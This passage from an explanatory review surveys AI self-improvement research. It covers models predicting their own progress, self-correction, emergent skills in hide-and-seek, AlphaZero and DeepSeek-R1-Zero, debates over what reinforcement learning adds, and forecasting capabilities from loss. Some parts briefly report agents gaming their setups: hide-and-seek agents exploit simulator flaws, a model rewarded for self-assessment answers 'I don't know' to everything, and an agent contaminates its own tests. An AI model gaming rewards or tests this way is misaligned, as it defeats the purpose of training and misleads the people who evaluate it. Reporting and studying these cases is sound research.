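4. A modifier, M, uses the score to write a new text, which runs next.

If f_T stands for the simulation, the new text is

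$$e' = M(V(f_T(e)))$$

They prove that, starting from such a program, some series of changes can reach any program text, including one with a new evaluator or modifier. They also prove that a finite program needs a self-description if it can work out and make any chosen change to any part of itself without anyone supplying its text. Even if the chosen change is to leave everything as it is, the program must still write out its successor, so it must be able to produce its whole text. No finite text can contain a full copy of itself as one of its parts, so the program must store a description and expand it, as von Neumann's machine does.

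A further theorem shows that no evaluator can decide, for every possible successor, whether it would meet a given standard of performance, so the program simulates only a limited number of steps.

The introspection threshold is a conjecture that systems without this kind of self-description cannot sustain recursive self-modification, and that their improvement will level off or reverse. The necessity theorem supports the conjecture only inside the formal model, and Zhang and colleagues say its relevance to actual language models is an open question.

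Even within the model, the assumptions allow other routes to improvement. They exclude random changes and programs that get their own text from outside, as a coding agent does when it opens its own files. Zhang and colleagues place both kinds of system below the threshold because they expect random changes to degrade a system and consider a program that gets its text from outside dependent on outside help. But a dependent system can still improve, and useful improvement doesn't require the ability to make every possible change.

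The proofs also don't establish how fast a system can learn. To show that every text is reachable, Zhang and colleagues have the program go through all possible texts in order of length and accept each one. Starting from an empty text, the program needs more than 10³⁰ steps to reach a text of 100 bits. A system can therefore have a complete description of itself and still search blindly. To learn faster, it has to predict which exercises or changes will help.

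### Learners that predict their own progress

A learner can gain more from choosing its exercises well when useful ones are rarer. Exercises that it always solves or always fails teach it little. If a fraction q of the exercises is useful, a learner that picks at random spends about a fraction q of its practice on useful ones, so perfect choices can speed up learning by a factor of at most about 1/q. That factor is 2 if half the exercises are useful and 1,000 if one in a thousand is.

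*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) tested a case in which useful practice is rare. Its agent, a small language model with 248 million parameters, acts in a text world where it can pick up objects, grow plants and raise animals. Of the agent's 25,000 goals, 80% are impossible with the objects available, and 0.1% involve raising a carnivore. An agent that chose goals at random would spend about 500 of its 500,000 attempts on carnivores.

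MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the language model on the agent's recent successes and failures, to predict the chance C(g) that the agent will achieve a goal g. It estimates progress by comparing this prediction with one from an earlier version of the predictor:

$$\text{progress}(g) = \left| C_{now}(g) - C_{earlier}(g) \right|$$

The agent then practises goals roughly in proportion to this number, with some chosen at random. It spends little time on goals it has mastered or can never achieve, because neither kind shows any change. Since a decline counts as much as an improvement, the agent also returns to goals it is starting to forget.

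With MAGELLAN, the agent reached a success rate of at least 90% on every type of goal. It did not do so when it chose goals at random or kept a separate record of its results for each goal. The separate records had too little data, because 500,000 attempts average only 20 per goal. MAGELLAN avoids this problem by applying what it learns about one goal to similar ones. The results were poor when the researchers stopped the predictor's language model from adapting during training.

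They also compared predicted and actual success rates on new goals. The average errors, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

| Type of goal | MAGELLAN | Separate record for each goal | Groups defined by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Raise a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Raise a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
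| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The perfect score for carnivores in the third column is misleading. A method with separate records assumes the agent will fail at any goal it has not tried, and this agent never learned to raise carnivores, so the assumption was correct.

The agent learned fastest when experts had sorted the goals into groups, although its estimates were then hardly better than MAGELLAN's. The experts had put all the impossible goals into one group, which the agent could quickly dismiss. In this case, knowing more about the tasks helped the agent more than knowing more about itself. When Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals partway through training, MAGELLAN's estimates helped if the agent was already making progress on some type of goal, but gave it no guidance if it was making none.

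Kim, Jang and Yang (2025), in *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3 models to solve mathematics problems and to make predictions about their own attempts. For each problem, the model predicts the share of its attempts that will succeed, how long a correct answer will be and which mathematical concepts will help. If the true success rate is p and the prediction is p̂, this part of the reward is

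$$0.01^{|p - \hat{p}|}$$

so an error of 15 percentage points halves it. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the 4B model averaged 49.5%, compared with 42.5% after ordinary training. The 14B model averaged 60.6%, compared with 56.8%.

These gains don't show that the models used their self-knowledge, because nothing in this version of the method acts on the predictions. Learning to name the relevant concepts may simply be good mathematics training. Accuracy rose fastest while the predictions were becoming more realistic, but the timing doesn't show which caused the other.

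Another version uses the predictions to skip problems that the model consistently predicts it will solve every time or never, and to cut off answers that run well past their predicted length. It matched the results of ordinary training 1.28 times as fast. The gain is modest, as one would expect if much of the practice was already useful.

It is harder for an agent to predict what a change to its own code will do. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, added such predictions to hyperagents, the agents that can edit both how they do tasks and how they improve. Before the system tests an edit, a forecasting program predicts the result on each task. The agent gets one chance to revise the edit if

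$$\hat{y} - b < y_{parent}$$

where ŷ is the predicted score, b corrects for the forecaster's usual bias, and y_parent is the score of the version that the agent is editing. The real test then goes ahead whatever the forecast. Every few rounds the agent also rewrites the forecasting program, and the system adopts the new version only if it predicts later results more accurately.

On coding tasks, a measure that rewards finding good agents early was 0.306 with forecasting and 0.210 without it, a 46% lead. But forecasting takes extra computing, and the lead shrank to 10.9% when both systems were limited to the same number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). On 166 tasks that neither system had used, the forecasting system's final agents scored 13.25 points higher than the starting agent, compared with 5.42 points higher for the other system's.

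Xie and colleagues also tested agents that revised every edit without seeing a forecast, and concluded that the forecasts had a benefit beyond that of the extra revision. The evolved forecaster also helped when they moved only that component to a new subject, grading mathematics. These results are the most direct evidence that predicting the effects of one's own changes speeds up self-improvement. But the forecaster works from code and past results, so an outside observer with the same records could run it equally well.

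### What a wrong estimate costs

Skipping exercises, like filtering one's own answers, helps only if the learner can tell the good ones from the bad. If it skips useful and useless exercises at the same rate, it is left with less material in the same mix. Kim and colleagues' method does not return to skipped problems, so an exercise skipped because of a wrong prediction is lost. Ordinary training would make such mistakes likely, since their model, after such training, predicted a success rate above 80% when its actual rate was much lower.

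Errors do more damage when the model also grades its own work, because a wrong judgement then becomes a wrong change to the weights. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, reduced this damage by giving less weight to updates the model was unsure about. Across 19 benchmarks and four small models, their method had the best average results in mathematics and general reasoning. Even imperfect confidence estimates can evidently help set how much a model learns from an answer.

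Training a model to know itself can also backfire. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded a model only when its account of its knowledge matched its actual answers. The model learned to reply "I don't know" to every question, which made its self-assessments easy to get right but left its accuracy near zero. A different learning rate raised accuracy to only 36%. A method that did not reward self-assessment alone avoided this loss of accuracy.

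Self-correction is a similar case. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first. If a model then revises its answers, spoiling a share s of the right ones and repairing a share r of the wrong ones, its new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1 - s) + (1 - a)r$$

If a model starts at 80% accuracy, then makes 10% of its right answers wrong and corrects 30% of its wrong ones, its accuracy drops to 78%. To improve from 80%, it has to correct wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong. Reliable feedback removes this risk by showing which answers are already right and should be left unchanged.

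Zhang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Huang and colleagues (not the R-Zero team), which found that language models often gave worse answers after reviewing their reasoning without outside feedback. According to Liu and colleagues, later research on reasoning models found that flawed reflection can reinforce errors while the model remains highly confident.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a 12B model that trained on its own feedback over several turns reached 52.8% accuracy, close to the 53.6% it reached with known correct answers. But across the experiments, internal feedback did not reliably teach models to solve much harder problems. The paper suggests that this feedback may mainly bring out abilities the models already have.

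Reflection is more dependable when the model can see which answers were wrong. *Learn Like Humans* (Hou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) had a model compare failed answers with the correct ones, sort the errors into six categories and write advice for each type of question. With GPT-3.5, an older model, this raised accuracy on a multilingual test of school mathematics from 63.5% to 74.3% with the best prompting method. On a test of graduate-level science, two kinds of advice each helped one method when used separately, but using them together lowered its score from 36.4% to 32.7%. People supplied the correct answers and the error categories, and a validation set determined which advice to use for which questions.

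### Improvement without a self-model

Evolution shows that improvement does not require self-knowledge. Yudkowsky describes it as design and testing with no intelligence, and emphasizes that it took a very long time to produce human intelligence. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents read their own code, but the system relies on outside tests to decide which changes were good.

The model that makes the changes may not need much insight either. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash did programming tasks while Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself or the much weaker GPT-OSS-20B edited its scaffold. All three reduced a fault in which the agent contaminated its own tests. The researchers think the system diagnosed failures in enough detail that even a weak model could do the editing.

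*SelfSearch* (2026) offers contrary evidence. Its agents revised themselves using records of their earlier self-modifications, without being tested on the tasks they would later do. The resulting scaffolds also worked with models from other families. Records of an agent's own changes can therefore partly replace outside tests, although these agents still learned from outside feedback whenever a tool failed to run.

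Agents may also ignore the chance to change how they learn. In an experiment in *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), a hyperagent was free to edit all its code and kept 80 changes, but none were to the part that makes improvements. In variants that explicitly allowed changes to that part, between 20.5% and 45.2% of the changes kept were of this kind. Intrinsic metacognition, in Liu and van der Schaar's sense, may therefore depend on people asking for it.

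On present evidence, a system can improve without self-knowledge, but estimates of its own abilities and forecasts of how it will change can help it improve faster. It may not matter whether this knowledge belongs to the learner. Hou and colleagues got similar results when a different model wrote the advice. In *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026), a 4B model trained to revise its own instructions did this better than larger models without that training, and it could also guide other models without further training. These gains come from records of successes, failures and past changes, and introspection in the strict sense plays no clear part in them. Nobody has yet shown that an ability like noticing an injected concept helps a model choose what to practise.

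A better experiment would train the same learner three times on the same budget, once with its own estimates, once with those of an equally well-informed outsider, and once with its own estimates shuffled among the tasks. If shuffling the estimates slowed learning, the information in them must matter. If the learner also learned more slowly with the outsider's estimates than with its own, it would matter that the knowledge was its own. None of the experiments described here makes both comparisons.

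## How skills nobody planned arise

The last step in the argument is that faster learning leads to skills nobody expected. Ordinary training already produces such skills. Most of the best-documented examples come from systems that knew little about themselves and had little control over their own training, so they show how unplanned skills arise in general but not what self-direction adds.

### Pressure from other learners

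In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each time step, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and lost one otherwise. The seekers' score was the reverse. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they earned no points for doing so.

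The agents' strategies developed in six stages.

1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to push boxes together and lock them to form a shelter.
3. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to use ramps to jump into the shelter.
4. Ten million games later, the hiders began dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before they built.
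5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter, a move that the researchers called box surfing.
6. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter.

Each new strategy changed the problem that the other team faced. Ramps, for example, could help the seekers only after the hiders had learned to build walls. OpenAI also tried rewarding agents for reaching unfamiliar situations instead of for winning, and those agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose.

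According to Quanta Magazine, Baker and colleagues predicted that the agents would chase, hide and build forts. They thought that defending against ramps would be the last stage, and the two that followed surprised them. Box surfing worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the floor, and any box in its grip moved with it. The agents found other flaws too. Some hiders left the arena, shielding themselves with boxes as they went.

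Nobody rewarded tool use or predicted box surfing. The designers had written every rule of the environment but did not know everything the rules allowed.

The skills did not carry over well to other tasks. Agents that had played hide-and-seek did slightly better than two comparison groups on three of five tests in the same simulator. When the task was to build a shelter around an object, they learned a little more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though they had built shelters in hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues also doubted that a seventh strategy would appear in this arena, and fewer stages appeared when they varied the arena less from game to game.

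### Search beyond human practice

DeepMind built AlphaZero to play board games as well as possible, so its strength was intended. But it had learned without human games, and nobody knew which ideas it used to choose its moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find some of those ideas in chess and teach them to people.

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, much as later researchers did when they injected the pattern for "bread" into a language model. AlphaZero's search considers many lines of play and prefers one. The researchers looked for a direction v that separates the preferred line from the rejected ones:

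$$v \cdot z^{+} \geq v \cdot z^{-}$$

Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. A direction that satisfies this for many positions may capture a reason for AlphaZero's choices.

Many such directions are familiar or useless to people, so the researchers applied two filters. They tested novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games explained the direction better than patterns from human games did. To test whether the concept could be learned, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in new ones.

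Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they attempted new puzzles of the same kind. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

A before-and-after comparison of four players can't rule out that some of the gain came from getting used to the puzzles. In the version published in *PNAS*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) describe the study as preliminary and a proof of concept. Still, some of the best players in the world solved few of these puzzles at first, which suggests the concepts were unfamiliar.

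This is mainly an example of people noticing a skill late. AlphaZero became superhuman in 2017, and researchers took about six years to isolate ideas of this kind and show them to players who could use them.

### Reward for results only

AlphaZero's moves are hard to explain, but a language model writes out much of its reasoning, so people can watch new habits appear during training. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason without showing it how. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also published in *Nature*, describes the method. The company took a model that had only been pretrained and had it attempt each problem 16 times. It rewarded the model for giving a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning in the designated place, but did not score the reasoning itself.

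On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. In one solution, it stopped partway through the algebra, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and went back over the steps.

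DeepSeek did not reward self-checking, but it had hoped for something similar. It left out human demonstrations because it suspected they would limit what the model could discover. Accuracy and response length also rose sharply after 8,200 training steps because the developers doubled the maximum response length.

Sceptics mainly object that the model could already reflect on its work before it was trained into R1-Zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the original model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 mathematics questions. It already wrote "Aha!" and "wait" and sometimes went back to verify a problem. R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without.

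Liu and colleagues also found a possible reason for the growing length that has nothing to do with better thinking. Under GRPO, the training method, a wrong answer gets a negative advantage A if other attempts at the same problem succeed. In the version they analysed, the method then divides by the length L of the response, so the push on each token is proportional to

$$\frac{A}{L}$$

Training therefore penalises a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens only a fifth as much per token as a wrong answer of 1,000. Over time, this favours long wrong answers over short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, along with a second bias, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and the model reasoned about as well as before.

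Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. They examined 18 cases in which developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model that rarely used the word. Accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" remained almost absent in 17 of the 18 cases. One 32B model improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and used the word only 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. Similar phrases, such as "hold on" and "let me check", did not replace it.

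The word "wait" usually came from training data. In OLMo-3, an open model whose makers released every stage of training, it appeared about 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the first stage of pretraining. The rate rose to about 4 after a second stage, whose data included written-out reasoning from other models, and reinforcement learning then raised it to nearly 13. Of 14 models that started without the word and trained on written-out reasoning, 13 began using it.

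This shows that a striking phrase is poor evidence of a new skill, and that reinforcement learning can greatly increase accuracy without the phrase appearing. Part of that increase may be superficial, since a pretrained model can score badly just because the prompt format doesn't suit it, as Kou and colleagues note for the 32B model. How much of the rest is new ability is one of the main disputes about this kind of training.

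### New ability or more reliable ability

The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Researchers don't know p, so they usually draw a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate how often a random selection of k would include a correct one:

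$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is. With a large k, the measure comes closer to showing what the model can do at all.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@128 falls. Suppose a test has two problems, and a pretrained model solves each of them 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, but pass@128 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%.

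Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but their starting models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics test, a 32B starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 gradually fell.

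With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning in the answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a test of school mathematics, the starting model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The results were similar on programming tests, where lucky guesses were less likely because a solution had to pass every check.

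They concluded that this kind of training makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but does not give it fundamentally new ones. By contrast, a model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model stayed ahead of its starting point at every k. The first kind of training also left much of the starting model's ability unused. With six different algorithms, the trained models' pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256.

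ProRL, a project at Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. It argued that reinforcement learning can lead a model to solutions its starting model would not find, given unfamiliar kinds of problems and much longer training. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Training made some of them solvable, but the model also lost the ability to solve problems it could solve before, and these losses increasingly offset the gains as training continued. Training only on the problems with no early successes raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult tests. A fall in overall pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new.

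Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, counted gains and losses across several models and found that the losses were larger. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for problems a model rarely solves. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts and training samples eight attempts at a time, 92% of those groups contain no success. Training can then commit the model to a common wrong approach before it produces a correct one.

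The measure can't fully settle whether an ability is new, because the answer depends partly on how rare a success can be and still count. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a problem that looks impossible for the model may be one it solves very rarely. Yue and colleagues point out that with enough attempts, even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution.

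*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute, concludes that the effect of training depends on how close a problem is to the limit of what the model can do. On problems the model already solves, training mainly makes it more reliable. On problems near the limit, new behaviour may appear. If the model never produces a correct answer to a problem, it can't improve on that problem directly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond its starting ability.

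These findings matter for systems that direct their own learning, because most of them train by reinforcement learning on their own attempts. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's gains, for example, may have come largely from eliciting abilities the underlying model already had. Such a learner could still surprise people by reliably doing something it used to do once in a thousand attempts, too rarely for anyone to have noticed.

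### Combining old skills

A model might also gain a new ability by combining skills it already has. A model with 100 separate skills could combine them in 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, far more than its developers could test one by one.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7, for instance, a player can reach 40 or 28:

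$$(3+5) \times (7-2) = 40 \qquad\qquad 3 + (5 \times (7-2)) = 28$$

The first solution is balanced, because it joins two small calculations of equal size. The second nests each calculation inside the next, towards the right. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and use arrangements they had not practised, so they seemed to be reusing parts of solutions. The models learned shallow, balanced arrangements before deep, unbalanced ones, and continued to have trouble with those that nest to the right. This may be because a model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to the outer steps of such a solution before writing the inner ones.

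Larger gains appear when training includes combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing mathematics problems in pairs, so that the model had to solve one before it could solve the other. It then tested models on chains of three. A 4B model solved 69% of these, compared with 40% after training on the separate problems. For a 14B model, the figures were 80% and 70%. The models had not trained on chains of three, so they had learned something general about carrying a result from one problem to the next.

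It is less clear whether a model can learn to combine skills it has never seen combined. Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach this to a model that already has the separate skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) reported a different result with chains of small problems in a finite field, a number system that wraps around like the hours on a clock. One model was first trained on worked examples that included chains of two problems, and reinforcement learning then made it much better at chains of three to five. Another model was first trained only on single problems. It could solve each part of a chain, but the same reinforcement learning did not improve its results on chains at all, perhaps because it solved too few of them to learn from.

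*Select and Improve* acknowledges the conflict with Yuan and colleagues and suggests that the answer depends on the setting. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) also treats it as unclear how far models can learn completely new skills this way.

Similar skills seem easier to combine than dissimilar ones. In *OMEGA* (2025), researchers trained models on separate mathematical skills, and the models often reached more than 69% accuracy on each. This training did not reliably help with problems that required two skills at once, and it did not help at all with problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. When a problem called for a different strategy from the one the model had practised, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

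In all these experiments, researchers were looking for combinations, so the results were not unforeseen in the way box surfing was. The experiments show that a model can gain an ability without training on that exact task, provided it has already practised something similar.

### Spillover from general training

Some skills are useful far beyond the tasks on which a model learned them. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited its release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously.

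To repair a fault, a programmer has to work out what the code does with input that its author didn't expect, and an attacker needs the same understanding to exploit the fault. A model that has this understanding and can run programs, read the errors and try again for hours has most of what it needs to search for weaknesses. Its pretraining text probably also included many descriptions of past attacks, because many are online.

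Mythos Preview is therefore a good example of a model with a skill that nobody aimed for, if this account of its training is right. Outsiders can't fully check the account.

Mythos Preview's hacking ability is a weaker example of a skill that nobody predicted, because AI models were already getting better at hacking quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute had been tracking this in tests since 2023. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete tasks for beginners. In the institute's tests, Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it access. The institute called this a step up in a field that was already advancing rapidly. Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with the model, describes a "striking leap" in scores on many tests compared with Claude Opus 4.6. People who followed the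 institute's results could have expected a model that was better at hacking, even if they couldn't say when it would arrive or how large the improvement would be.

Anthropic limited the release because of this skill. It gave early access to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses before a similar model became widely available.

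### Sudden jumps with scale

An attack with several stages succeeds only if every stage does, so steady progress can look sudden. This effect is central to an older dispute about what happens as developers build larger models.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, researchers could not predict the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did much better.

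Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model that gets three digits of a four-digit sum right scores zero, the same as a model that writes nonsense. When they gave partial credit for the models' arithmetic, the jumps turned into gradual improvement. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

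A task with 20 steps shows how this works. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the whole task is

$$P = p^{20}$$

If p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the chance of full success rises from 12% to 82%. Suppose each new generation of a model makes half as many mistakes per step as the one before.

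| Generation | Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 90% | 12% |
| 4 | 95% | 36% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 60% |
| 6 | 98.75% | 78% |

Accuracy on each step improves gradually, and by less with each generation. But someone who watches only the final score sees two generations that hardly ever succeed, followed by a rapid climb. The early progress may not show up in the score at all. If researchers give the second-generation model 50 such tasks, there is a 56% chance that it fails them all and the published score is zero, even though the model has halved its error rate per step.

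Partial credit would have revealed the gradual improvement, but the jump in the final score still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done. An attack that fails at the nineteenth stage does little damage, and a program with one fatal error may not run. The ability to finish the task can therefore appear quickly and have large effects, even when the skills behind it have been improving for years.

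The example also helps with the dispute over whether training creates new abilities or improves existing ones. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the 20-step task about once in a million attempts. It would almost certainly fail all 256 attempts in a pass@256 test, and so be scored as unable to do the task. If training raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it succeeds about once in eight attempts. Measured by tasks, the model has gained a new ability, even though it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the effect of reinforcement learning in this way. A model that practises problems it can already solve gets better at the individual steps, until it can complete longer chains that it used to fail almost every time.

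In real tasks, unlike in the example, an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. If it makes a mistake in 10% of steps but fixes half of those mistakes, its effective accuracy per step is 95%, and its success rate on the whole task rises from 12% to 36%. A modest gain in self-checking can therefore cause a large jump in what an agent can finish.

Scoring methods do not explain every jump. In 2024, Du and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even when the researchers used smooth measures that give partial credit. So some abilities may really begin at a threshold, and a forecaster who sees only models above that loss would see no improvement from which to predict them.

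## Predicting and detecting unforeseen skills

Developers can often forecast how well a planned model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting which skills it will have. Once a model has a skill, they find it only if someone looks for it and knows how to get the model to use it.

### Forecasting the loss

When developers train a series of models by the same method and give each one more computing power, the pretraining loss (the error in predicting text) usually falls along a smooth curve:

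$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and L∞ is the part of the loss that more computing cannot remove. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to small runs. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in C cuts the removable part by about 11%. OpenAI used such a curve to forecast GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

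The forecast depends on the training method staying the same, but some new methods barely help small models and greatly help large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A developer who tested the design only at the small scale would underestimate the capabilities of the next large model.

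The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began falling much faster in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published measurements going back to GPT-3.5, made on a fixed set of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so a forecast that extended the first line would have been badly wrong within months.

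The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that part of the bend is an artefact, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI admits that it kept only a small amount of code for the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

### From loss to particular skills

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave most of the question open. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that loss is a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but misses this later progress because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

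*Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) report several comparisons between loss and Anthropic's internal index, which combines many capability tests into one score.

| Models | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | Roughly the same | 127 and 149 |
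| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Better for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

The index scores come from tests run under different settings, so small differences mean little, but a 22-point gap between two models with about the same loss is harder to attribute to the settings.

Lower loss seems to bring new skills, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He adds that he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (reproduced by Mowshowitz).

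A loss from one company also can't serve as a warning level for another, because developers measure loss per token and their models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same 100 words equally well, with a total loss of 104. If one splits the words into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65.

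### Ways to forecast a skill

All-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress, so one remedy is a finer score. For GPT-4, OpenAI forecast performance on a set of programming problems by averaging the logarithm of the pass rate p:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log p] = a\,C^{-k}$$

A rise in pass rate from 0.1% to 1% barely changes an ordinary score, but on this scale it counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. The forecast used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The method needs enough attempts to measure very low pass rates, and it can't use problems that no small model ever solves. OpenAI also described a task on which larger models did steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

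Another remedy uses trends across many existing models, which saves training a new series. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues found that a few underlying factors explained most of the differences between about a hundred public models on standard tests, and that performance on harder tasks followed these factors fairly smoothly. The research institute Epoch AI applies a similar idea in its Epoch Capabilities Index. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index places models and benchmarks on a common scale, so a model doesn't have to take every test. In its simplest form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

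$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

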